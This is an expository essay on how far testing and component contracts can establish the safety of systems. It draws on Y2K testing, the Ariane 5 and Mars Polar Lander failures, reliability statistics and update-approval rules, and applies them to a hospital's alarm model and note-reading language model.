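In 1997, Chrysler tested a whole factory by shutting down its Sterling Heights assembly plant and setting all the clocks to 31 December 1999. Atlee's *Y2K Breakdowns Which Have Already Happened* reproduces a *Detroit Free Press* report in which Robert Eaton, Chrysler's chairman, said that the security system shut down and nobody could get out of the plant. The company had expected some computer faults but had not anticipated that one.

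The story comes from Chrysler's chairman and a newspaper, without a technical report, so the cause of the fault is uncertain. A separate test of the security system might also have revealed it. But a carmaker checking its production computers has little reason to test the door security first, and setting every clock in the building forward tests even the equipment that nobody thought to list.

The Chrysler test also shows that testing can cause trouble, since it triggered a fault that shut people in. FFIEC warned banks not to roll a computer's clock forward without consulting the manufacturer, because this could cause serious problems that might not appear immediately. It also told them not to test in the environment where they processed their daily business, although they could set aside part of an existing computer only for tests. GAO recommended a separate test facility with duplicate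 databases, so that test data could not corrupt real records. These precautions made testing safer but less realistic, because anything the builders forgot to copy went untested, which in Chrysler's case might have included the security system.

### Whether the effort was necessary

Martyn Thomas, a former Deloitte consultant, argues that the date problem was serious and that the repairs prevented major failures. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at the University of Cambridge, found only minor faults. Both could be right about the systems they knew. The disagreement matters because one would expect a quiet new year whether the repairs had worked or there had been little to repair.

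Several findings support Anderson. The four faults in the securities test were mild, as were most of the faults that medical device makers reported. In CFO's *Testing the Code*, the aircraft engine maker Pratt & Whitney said that every fault its testing had uncovered was minor.

However, most of these systems had already been repaired, and the faults that remain after a repair are little evidence of what would have happened without it. In a pilot test of 400 programs, Pratt & Whitney found that 3% of the repaired ones needed another change. It found no errors in the programs it had left alone, but it had left them alone because they did not appear to use dates. The pilot therefore supports the company's choice of what to repair, but it can't show that the repaired programs would have worked without repair.

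Evidence from unrepaired systems is more favourable to Thomas. The Christian Science Monitor's *Early birds fix the bug* reports that Hawaiian Electric's system "just stopped working", in a company analyst's words, when it was tested for the date problem. Some customers might have lost power. At Corning, the glass manufacturer, software failed during ordinary work when staff tried to enter contracts that expired in 2000, and the repair took several weeks. These cases show that some serious faults were real, but not how common they were, because a newspaper would naturally choose dramatic examples.

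The effort was probably necessary for many central systems and excessive for much of the equipment around them. At Henry Ford Hospital, for example, only about 3% of medical devices had needed any action. Organisations could not always tell beforehand which systems needed work, so they had to examine some that turned out to be harmless. That does not justify the unnecessary upgrades that, by Thomas's own account, some suppliers sold.

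### What the tests depended on

The testers knew what would trigger a failure and what the right answer was. They also had a deadline and some control over changes after the test. Testers of a learned system, such as the hospital's alarm model, have these advantages only in part.

FFIEC could list the dates on which programs were likely to fail, but nobody can write a similar list of conditions for the alarm model. It might miss patients whose heart medicine keeps their pulse low while they deteriorate, and the hospital may not think of testing this group until the model has missed several of them. Testers can try many kinds of patient, but they have to search for the conditions that cause failures as well as test them.

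The brokers also knew what each simulated trade should produce, so a single wrong result was enough to start an investigation. The alarm model's developer says it catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate. Since it misses one in five even when it works as described, one missed patient does not prove a fault. The hospital needs many patients with known outcomes to tell whether the model has become worse. The language model that reads the nurses' notes is easier to check, because a nurse can usually tell whether an entry matches the note.

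This difference also affects proxy tests. Two banks that use the same software on the same equipment should calculate the same interest on the same loan. Two hospitals may also get the same score from the alarm model for the same patient, but they treat different patients, so the model's error rate can be acceptable in one hospital and too high in the other. A proxy test for a learned system would have to match the patients as well as the software and hardware.

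The deadline made cooperation easier. Hundreds of firms gave up the same six weekends because they all faced the same date, and in January 2000 they would learn whether the repairs had worked. Deployers of AI components have no common date. A model's retirement date can force its users to test a replacement, but each developer sets its own dates, and users may not notice for months that a replacement performs slightly worse.

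Canadian securities regulators advised firms to halt all system changes and upgrades for the rest of 1999 after completing their tests. Where a change was unavoidable, FFIEC's rule let a bank test less if the vendor had not changed any date calculation. The hospital cannot reduce its testing in this way when a model is retrained, because new weights can change the model's answer for any patient, including those for whom the old version worked well. It can still keep using the version it tested if it holds a copy of the weights or if the developer keeps that version available, but it then does without the developer's later corrections.

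## Why components that meet their claims can fail together

Two bank programs with different pivot years could each handle dates correctly and still disagree about when a loan was due. Other components can fail together in a similar way, because a developer's claim depends on conditions that someone else has to meet. The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer's claim about a component holds only under certain assumptions about its inputs and its use.
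2. The deployer has to make those assumptions true, because the developer does not control the place of use.
3. The developer leaves some assumptions unstated, and the deployer cannot check some of the others.
4. The deployer therefore cannot conclude from the claim alone that the component will perform as claimed in its own setting.

The alarm model's 80%, for instance, may depend on blood results being no more than six hours old. If the developer states this, the integrator can make the software discard older results. But if the developer's test records contained only fresh results, the developer may never have thought about their age, in which case nobody checks it. The figure may also depend on nurses measuring blood pressure as carefully as those in the test hospitals did, which the buying hospital would find hard to check even if the developer mentioned it.

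The hospital lacks some of the evidence for the claim, but the claim may still be true and the ward may still be safe. The claim would carry over to the ward if developers could list every assumption behind it and deployers could check them all.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Computer scientists write this kind of claim as a contract: if the inputs satisfy condition A, the outputs satisfy condition G. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they use the contracts of connected components to work out what the whole system will do.

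*Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016), a presentation by the aerospace company Rockwell Collins, contains contracts for two small components, called the doubler and the adder here. Both assume an input below 20. The doubler guarantees an output of less than twice its input, and the adder guarantees an output of less than its input plus 15.

Suppose an engineer feeds the doubler's output into the adder. If the doubler's input is below 10, its output is below 20, so the adder's assumption holds and the final result is below 35. The engineer can prove this without looking inside either component. But if the doubler's input is 15, its contract allows an output of 29, which violates the adder's assumption. The adder's contract then allows any output, so the system can fail even though both components satisfy their contracts.

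The reasoning is harder when two components depend on each other's output. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, gives the usual rule. If one component ensures property p whenever the other ensures property q, and the other ensures q whenever the first ensures p, then under certain technical conditions the pair ensures both. The conditions are necessary because the argument is circular. Two people who each promise to pay once the other has paid can both keep their promises without either paying. One remedy is to show that each component starts correctly and afterwards relies only on what the other has already done.

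Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, also points out that developers who build components for general use do not know what those components will be connected to, so it would take luck or unusual foresight for the components' assumptions and guarantees to fit together.

### Safety elements out of context

Carmakers have a formal procedure for this problem. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a part designed without a particular vehicle in mind. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues describe the steps in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. The supplier makes assumptions about what the vehicle will require of the part and what other equipment will surround it. It derives safety requirements from these assumptions, then builds the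 part and tests it against those requirements. When the integrator puts the part into a vehicle, it must confirm that the assumptions hold. If one does not, the integrator can redesign the surrounding system, have the part modified, or choose another part.

One example is software that moves a lifting arm to a preset position and is reused in two construction machines. A developer can promise some of its behaviour for any machine, but other behaviour, such as its accuracy, may depend on the machine's physical properties.

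Chip makers word their statements accordingly. Texas Instruments says that one of its components "aids in achieving systematic integrity up to ASIL-B", the second lowest of the standard's four safety levels. This describes how the part can contribute to a safe vehicle, which is all the supplier can claim. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption of use. One of Renesas's examples of such an assumption is that the surrounding system protects messages from end to end. If an assumption does not fit the new setting, Renesas starts an impact analysis.

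The procedure shows who must check what, but it can cover only the assumptions that somebody has written down. Graydon and Bate argue in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts* that no developer can know that its list of assumptions is complete. People cannot reliably name everything their software relies on, and nobody can prove that a mathematical model of the software's surroundings includes everything important.

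Their example is a program that estimates how much fuel a heavy vehicle has left. The program cannot hurt anyone on its own, but a wrong estimate can mislead the driver into running out of fuel, and some large vehicles become hard to control without engine power. The supplier of a general-purpose fuel estimator may not know which vehicles those are, so the estimator's safety requirements are partly guesses.

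### The loss of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the independent inquiry board's report, shows how a reused component can meet its specification and still destroy the system around it.

The component was the inertial reference system, a set of motion sensors with its own computer. It calculated the rocket's orientation and velocity and sent them to the main computer, which steered the rocket. The reference system's design was nearly the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

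One part of its software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in its last seconds. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

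The alignment software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value never reached that limit during the 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit. The conversion failed, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error.

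The rocket's backup unit had identical hardware and software, and it had failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the resulting forces tore the rocket apart.

The engineers knew that such conversions could fail. They had identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed these were physically limited or had a large safety margin, and because they were trying to keep the computer's workload below 80%. The board found no evidence that anyone had used flight path data to check this belief. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification.

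The supplier tested the unit rigorously, and in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 required. But the tests did not cover the flight path because the specification did not include it. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated motion signals for the expected flight would have exposed the fault.

Tests of the whole system also missed the fault. Engineers simulated the complete flight many times with much of the real equipment connected, but they replaced both reference units with software models. They had originally planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, because they considered the units fully qualified by separate tests and because the test facility could not produce precise enough signals for them. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that critical equipment was sound because it had passed its own tests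 or flown on Ariane 4. The engineers could have detected the fault if they had included the real units in the simulation. After the accident, a simulation using the unit's software and the actual flight path reproduced the failure.

The supplier could truthfully have certified that the unit met its specification and had a good record on Ariane 4, but the builders of Ariane 5 could not have learned from either statement whether the unit could fly on their rocket. Ariane 5 is still an imperfect example of sound parts in an unsound system, because the board blamed specification and design errors in the unit's software.

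### Whether a component can be safe on its own

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2016) that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its components. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability, the probability that it meets its specification under given conditions, by testing the valve alone. But it is meaningless to call the valve safe without knowing the plant it belongs to. Her view goes further than the argument at the start of this section, because it implies that even a complete list of assumptions would not turn a developer's test results into proof of safety.

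The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, as *Engineering a Safer World* describes it, supports her argument better than Ariane 5 does. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced brief false signals, which was normal for the legs. The software's designers understood such a signal to mean that the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but there was a mistake in the design that connected them.

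Leveson (2026) applies the same idea to hospitals in *Safety-III*. A laboratory can harm patients by analysing samples badly, but she considers it harder to prevent flawed communication between the laboratory and the physician, which may take place through the electronic record system. A hospital therefore has to control both the analysis and how results reach the physician.

The main reply is that developers can describe components well enough for others to combine them safely. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) presents contracts as a way for separate suppliers to design subsystems "while guaranteeing correct system integration".

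*Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001), written before Leveson's book, is more cautious. It concedes that certifying components separately is infeasible in general, and uses Concorde's tyres as an example. In normal operation, the tyres affect the aircraft through their contact with the runway and the heat they carry into the wheel bay. But a disintegrating tyre can pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. An engineer would not find this danger by studying the tyre alone, because it depends on where the tanks are.

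Rushby's proposal covers programs that share an aircraft's computers. The shared system must prevent a failed program from overwriting another program's memory or blocking its messages, so that the failed program can harm the others only by sending wrong data or by not doing its job. Each developer also states what its program will do when the programs around it fail. For example, software for the thrust reverser, which helps slow an aircraft after landing, may normally use data from the engine controller, but it must do something safe if the data stop or become corrupt.

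A hospital could ask the alarm model's developer for the same kind of statement, such as a guarantee that the model displays a warning when potassium results stop arriving. The hospital could check this by disconnecting the laboratory feed in a test system.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Rushby wrote in 2011 that engineers still could not generally guarantee a system's critical properties from those of its parts, and gave this as the reason the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines. Graydon and Bate would let a developer's safety evidence carry over to a new setting if the component's assumed safety requirements satisfy the real ones, the stated assumptions hold, and analysts find nothing in that setting that undermines the evidence. The last condition still requires somebody to study the whole system, as Leveson wants, but much of the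 work on the component is already done.

Contracts are most useful when somebody can find a component's limits by examining it. The Ariane board thought that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its operating limits, and that this would have revealed the mismatch with Ariane 5's flight path. An engineer could have found the limit of 32,767 in the code. Software tools can also search a design for hidden assumptions, as Rushby shows with a pair of processors that check each other's results.

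### The limits of a learned model

The alarm model's code does not specify which inputs the model can handle reliably. Its developer can state simple limits, such as a pulse between 20 and 250, and the software can reject anything outside them. These limits would catch a broken sensor or some unit errors, but would miss a patient with individually plausible values in a combination that was rare in the training records.

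The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. If the model had ten inputs and the developer divided each into ten bands, there would be ten billion combinations, and a million patient records could cover at most one in 10,000 of them. The problem is smaller in practice, because most combinations never occur in living patients and the model may do well on patients who fall between familiar cases. But the developer cannot list in advance all the combinations on which the model will do badly. For the language model that reads the nurses' notes, the developer cannot even divide the inputs into bands, because a nurse can write anything.

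The developer could instead state that the model is for patients similar to those in its tests. That is honest, but the hospital must then decide what "similar" means. For instance, patients on the heart medicine that slows the pulse may seem similar because they match the test patients in age and diagnosis.

The alarm model's guarantee is also weaker than the adder's. The adder's contract covers every input below 20, whereas the alarm model's developer promises only that the model will catch 80% of deteriorating patients in some population. Even if that rate is accurate, the hospital cannot tell from it which patients the model will miss. This matters when the hospital relies on another component, or a person, to catch the model's mistakes.

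### When the reviewer misses the same cases

Suppose the language model fails to record 1% of the symptoms in the nurses' notes, and a reviewer compares its entries with the notes. The reviewer may be a person or a second model. To test the reviewer, the hospital deletes correct entries at random, and the reviewer notices 90% of the gaps. If the reviewer does equally well on the model's own omissions, the share of symptoms that goes missing is:

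1% × 10% = 0.1%

But the model does not omit symptoms at random. It may fail on unusual abbreviations or on sentences with two negatives, and the reviewer may find these hard as well. If the reviewer catches only 30% of the model's omissions, the calculation becomes:

1% × 70% = 0.7%

Out of 100,000 symptoms, 700 now go missing instead of 100. The model's error rate has not changed, and the reviewer would still catch 90% of random omissions. The hospital's mistake was to multiply two separately measured rates, which is valid only if the reviewer catches the model's omissions as often as random ones. Without knowing how the errors overlap, the hospital can be sure only that at most 1% of symptoms will go missing, as long as the reviewer does not delete correct entries.

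Ariane 5's backup unit had the same weakness. Duplicate equipment protects well against random hardware faults, because two units seldom break at the same moment, but it doesn't protect against a design error that both units share. Likewise, Rushby notes that two processors that compare results cannot detect a fault if both produce the same wrong answer.

A second copy of a language model is therefore a poor reviewer of the first. A model from another developer may be better, but the two may have been trained on similar text and make mistakes on the same notes. A fixed rule that raises an alarm at very low blood pressure is likely to fail in different cases from the alarm model, although a badly fitted cuff could give both a wrong reading.

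To find out how much the errors overlap, the hospital has to test the reviewer on omissions the model actually made. If the model omits 1% of symptoms, staff would have to check about 10,000 symptoms by hand to find 100 omissions, and then see how many of those the reviewer notices without help.

The overlap can also change with an update. In the example, the model omits 1,000 of 100,000 symptoms and the reviewer catches 300 of those omissions. If a new version records those 300 symptoms correctly and changes nothing else, the developer can truthfully report that the error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.7%. The same 700 symptoms still go missing, so patients are no safer.

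## How much a test record proves, and what an update leaves of it

A hospital that cannot list every assumption behind a model can still run the whole system and count its failures. If the cases resemble those the system will meet later, the count also reflects the assumptions nobody wrote down. How much the hospital can conclude depends on the number of cases. After an update, it has to decide whether the earlier results still apply.

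### A run without failures

Consider the language model that turns nurses' notes into entries, and count as a failure any entry that reverses a note's meaning, such as "chest pain" where the nurse wrote "no chest pain". Suppose that every note has the same probability p of such a failure, and that a failure on one note does not affect the next. The probability that n notes in a row contain no failure is:

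(1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% bound, the hospital looks for the failure rate at which a clean run of this length would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the hospital therefore needs about 30,000 notes with no failures. If one failure turns up, it needs about 47,000 notes in total.

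Suppose the system handles 1,000 notes a day and the developer updates it every 14 days. Each version handles 14,000 notes, so even a perfect record supports a bound of only 2.1 in 10,000. No single version handles enough notes to show that it meets the target, however many years the hospital uses the system. The bound is weaker if staff check only a sample of the notes, or if the hospital is interested in one group of patients.

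| Notes checked without a failure | Number | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All notes for 30 days | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All notes for 14 days | 14,000 | 2.1 in 10,000 |
| One note in ten for 14 days | 1,400 | 21 in 10,000 |
| For 14 days, only patients on a drug that 2% take | 280 | 107 in 10,000 |

The hospital could postpone updates or pool its results with other hospitals. Three hospitals using the same version would check 42,000 notes in 14 days, enough for a bound of 0.7 in 10,000 if their notes are similar enough to count as one sample.

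### Targets too strict to test

The failure rates required for aircraft and nuclear plants are so low that they are hard to verify by testing even without updates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Such software runs for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so a test of one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

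Butler and Finelli of NASA also asked whether engineers could save time by using the record of earlier versions. In a reliability growth model, engineers plot how the failure rate fell with each repair and extend the trend to the newest version. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

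Testing takes less time when a system receives few inputs and testers can run it quickly. By the same arithmetic, a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to run. The alarm model is somewhat like this, because a hospital can run years of stored records through it overnight. But somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes much longer than running the program. Stored records also cannot show how nurses would have responded to the alarms.

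Littlewood and Strigini (1993) addressed the same problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) points out that a system can fall short of an ultrahigh dependability requirement and still pass any test its owner can afford. It also reports that Western aviation regulators accept evidence of good development practice instead of statistical proof that software meets the target. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for both, though usually for systems with less extreme targets, since a nuclear plant has several layers of protection.

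The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which asks how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance required, 275 million miles without a death. Strigini (2021) calculates that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Answering some of Kalra and Paddock's other questions would take hundreds of billions of miles, and they concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

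A larger fleet covers the distance sooner, but the calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same. If the developer of those 100 cars updated them every 14 days, each version would drive 840,000 miles. Driving that distance without a death would only rule out rates above about 360 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 330 times the human rate.

### What a new version inherits

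The hospital could treat every version as a new product and discard the old record, which would be wasteful if the developer had changed little. It could also treat the versions as one product and add up their cases, but a single bad update would make the total misleading.

A compromise is to carry over a belief. Suppose the hospital is 95% sure that the original version met the target, and 99% sure of each update that it did not raise the failure rate. The tenth update still meets the target if all eleven beliefs are true. The union bound, a basic rule of probability, says that the chance of at least one being false is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, so the hospital can be at least this sure:

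1 − 0.05 − (10 × 0.01) = 0.85

The rule holds even if the errors are related, for example because the same team made all ten updates. If the beliefs were independent, the figure would be slightly higher, at 86%. With an update every two weeks, the guaranteed figure falls to 69% after a year and to 50% after 45 updates. The hospital can stop the decline by running a new test on the current version.

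Both starting figures need justification. The 95% confidence in the 3/n bound means that a version with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run. The chance that this version meets the target also depends on how plausible each failure rate was before the test, so it may not be 95%. If the hospital had considered all rates from 0 to 100% equally likely, that chance would be close to 95%. The 99% is harder to support because it needs evidence about how often updates make the system worse, which experiments comparing model versions can partly supply.

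Part of the old record carries over without any assumptions about the update. Suppose staff have checked the old version's entries for 30,000 stored notes and found no failures. The hospital runs the new version on the same notes and finds that 600 entries differ. The other 29,400 are still correct because they have not changed, so staff need to check only the 600. If they find no failures, the new version has its own clean record of 30,000 notes, though staff checked only 2% of its entries. This works only while the stored notes resemble current ones and the developer has not used them in training. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the hospital also has to run it on each note more than once.

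### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference is a more general way to combine old and new evidence. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and revises it as results come in. Few people can defend a complete prior for one system, let alone for every pair of failure rates that an old system and its replacement might have. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few defensible beliefs and calculates the worst result that any prior consistent with them could give.

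*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to replacements. In one example, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. The chance that both beliefs are true is then at least 89%. In the remaining 11%, the new system might fail on every demand, so before any tests its expected failure rate could be as high as 11%. Ten tests without a failure reduce this worst case to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1%.

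More tests hardly help. The worst case is still 1 in 1,000 after 10,000 tests, because the assessor never claimed that the old system was better than that or that the new system was better than the old one. The figure can fall further if the assessor believes that the old system may be perfect. If the assessor gives that a 50% chance, 10,000 clean tests reduce the worst case to about 1 in 27,000. Such a belief may be reasonable for a simple program that shuts down a reactor, but not for a language model, which is almost certain to misread some note.

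The assessor can also use a long operating record to describe the old system's likely failure rates in full, but this does not always reduce the number of tests needed. In another example, an assessor who was 90% sure that the new system was no worse needed 100,000 clean tests to support a failure rate of 1.14 in 10,000. A simple 99% bound, calculated from the new system's tests alone, required about 40,400. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the comparison shows how many extra tests a 10% doubt about the new system can require. An assessor with no doubt needed fewer tests than the simple bound required.

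Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using an old system's record as the prior for a new one can make an assessor too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain, and right, that the new system is no worse. Suppose the old system was equally likely to fail on 1 in 10 demands or on 1 in 10,000. With that prior, a hundred clean tests of the new system would almost rule out the higher rate, and the expected rate would be about 1 in 10,000. But the new system may have improved only in the bad case, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. A system that fails on 1 in 100 demands passes a hundred tests more than a third of the time, so the assessor can't dismiss that possibility, and the correct expected rate is about 28 in 10,000.

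These calculations assume that the old and new systems do the same job in the same surroundings, and that the tests are independent and representative of real use. They also require a numerical level of confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had estimated this. They suggest that information about the design, formal analysis of the program and data on how often repairs succeed could help.

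The same mathematics applies when the surroundings change instead of the system. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an automated vehicle that moves to an area where difficult situations are less common. The assessor begins with 80% confidence in the vehicle and 90% confidence that the new area is no harder. After 200 clean scenarios in the new area, the worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises it to about 89.9%, but further old scenarios would add very little. The limit depends largely on the assessor's initial beliefs, so a long record from the old area cannot remove the doubt about whether that record applies in the new one.

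*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes two methods for using driving from before a software change as evidence about a vehicle's safety afterwards. The first assumes that the change was an improvement. The second also uses prior confidence that the software is free of faults, and can strengthen the safety claim when the vehicle has driven little since the change. Both assumptions are hard to justify for a retrained model.

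### Deploying in stages

A developer can make a smaller claim at first and extend it later. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new aircraft type, which may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, whereas the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights in service. The regulator needs enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for all future flights. Those months then provide evidence for the next six.

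Bishop and colleagues turned this practice into a method for automated vehicles. They calculate a "confidence horizon", which is how much more the vehicles can drive before the probability of an accident exceeds an accepted limit. Each safe mile extends the horizon, and the developer can use it to decide how quickly to enlarge the fleet.

A simple version of the calculation shows how short the horizon can be. Suppose the language model has handled 14,000 notes without a failure, and the hospital originally considered all failure rates equally likely. The chance that the next 14,000 notes also pass is 50%. For a 90% chance of no failure, the hospital can look ahead only about 1,550 notes, or a day and a half.

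Strong prior evidence extends the horizon and reduces the amount of testing needed. Bishop and colleagues report that the 275 million miles needed for automated cars would fall to 69 million if the assessor were already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target. But it is hard to see how a developer would get such confidence before the cars had driven very far. Strigini (2025) says in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that intensive and expensive analyses supporting claims of very rare accidents have often been wrong.

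Bishop and colleagues' basic model also assumes a constant probability of failure, so a fleet-wide update interrupts the record. The developer can limit how many people a bad update hurts by sending the new version to a few vehicles first and then to more, but the first users still travel with a version that has no road record. If another update follows in 14 days, all the stages of the release have to fit into that time.

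### How small losses add up

An assessor may conclude from a non-inferiority test that an update made nothing worse. No finite test can show that two versions are exactly equal, so the tester chooses a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and checks whether any loss from the update is smaller than that.

Small margins require many cases. Suppose versions 2.0 and 2.1 of the alarm model are equally good but give different answers for 4% of the patients who deteriorate. The hospital chooses a margin of one percentage point, accepts a 5% risk of passing a version that is a full point worse, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good. It then needs the records of about 2,500 patients who deteriorated, or about 50,000 patients in all if 5% of its patients deteriorate.

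Even a well-run test permits a slow decline when each version is compared with the one before it. If the first version catches 80% of deteriorating patients and every update loses the one percentage point the test permits, the tenth update catches 70%. This is an extreme case, because a version a full point worse would usually fail the test. But in the example above, a version half a point worse would pass about one time in three. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

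A margin of one percentage point is also far too wide for rare failures. If the language model reverses the meaning of 1 note in 10,000, the new version could do so in about 100 notes in 10,000 and still be within the margin.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the effects of different approval rules. The FDA had just proposed letting developers release changes under a procedure approved in advance, an early form of today's predetermined change control plans. The simulations compared each update with a reference on sensitivity, the share of positive cases that a model detects, and specificity, the share of negative cases that it classifies as negative. An update had to stay within five points of its reference on both measures and beat it on at least one.

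In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from version to version. In another, the proposed versions improved at first and then alternately worsened and improved. The table gives the average sensitivity of the model in use at the end.

| Approval rule | Slowly worsening proposals | Rising and falling proposals |
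|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, comparing each new version with the latest one allowed bio-creep. Comparing it with the first version prevented this, but in the second simulation the models soon became so much better than the original that later versions could lose much of the gain and still pass. Comparing it with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

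The limit on errors addresses the separate problem of repeated attempts. A developer that submits 20 unacceptable updates, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. Feng and colleagues therefore limit the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 periods. Each test uses part of this budget, and that part becomes available again once the test is far enough in the past. In another version of the rule, the developer earns extra budget by showing that an update is clearly better.

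This protection delays good updates. When the simulated developer kept retraining its model on more data, approving every update gave an average sensitivity of 92% over the whole run, compared with 83% under the error limit. By the end, both had reached about 95%.

The rule also depends on the better version staying better. When the researchers made the ranking of the versions change over time, the error limit gave an average sensitivity of 69%, slightly below the 71% from never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses how to control errors while the patient population changes. Feng and colleagues also suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and let the automatic rule handle updates in between.

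A hospital could compare a new version with all earlier ones on recent patients only if the earlier versions were still running. Once the developer has retired them, the hospital has only their answers to past cases.

### Objections to the calculations

The 3/n bound assumes that every note is an independent trial, but real notes are not independent. Suppose the 14,000 notes come from 50 nurses, and the model fails only on certain writing styles. If the model makes no mistakes, the hospital has evidence about 50 styles rather than 14,000. The hospital can then conclude only that at most about 6% of nurses write in a style that causes failures, which is a much weaker bound than 2.1 in 10,000.

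Bishop and colleagues think that independence is a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) is more careful and includes doubt about independence in the conservative calculation. The hospital's simplest precaution is to collect notes from more nurses and wards, since a thousand more notes from the same people may add little.

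Reused test data are a more serious problem, because they can make the bound meaningless. Suppose the model fails on 12 of 30,000 stored notes, and the developer retrains it until it handles all 12 correctly. The new version's perfect score is weak evidence of how it will handle new notes, because the developer has adapted it to the stored ones. Computer scientists have designed ways to reuse test data safely in machine learning competitions, but Feng and colleagues point out that these methods cannot evaluate an update that uses measurements missing from the old data, such as a new blood test. Feng and colleagues rely on newly collected data for their error limits. A hospital that does the same has to wait for new cases after each update, and is again limited to 14,000 per version. It can reuse its own stored notes more safely if it never shows them to the developer and reports only whether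 the version passed.

The most dangerous failures may be too rare to show up in testing. A system can write 30,000 notes without a failure and still have a fault that affects 1 in 50,000 and kills the patient each time. Testers can look instead at more frequent warning signs, such as near misses or times when a human driver has to take over from an automated car. These give results sooner, but researchers still have to establish how closely they are related to accidents.

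Testers can also concentrate on the cases where a particular failure can happen. The language model can turn "no chest pain" into "chest pain" only if the note says that a symptom is absent. If one note in ten does, checking 3,000 of those notes gives the same bound for this failure as checking 30,000 ordinary ones. The hospital could finish within the 14 days between updates by checking every such note in a month of stored records. This works only for failures that somebody has thought of, so the hospital still needs ordinary notes to find the others.

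## Medical AI tested by the hospitals that use it

Every hospital has a large set of test cases in its patient records. In external validation, researchers run a finished model on records of patients whose data the developer did not use to build it, then compare its output with what happened to those patients. Hospital engineers similarly retested certified equipment before the year 2000, but nobody published how many devices they had tested, whereas studies of medical AI report such numbers. The best-documented case is a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs.

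### How to score an alarm

Suppose a model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and the hospital later learns who developed sepsis.

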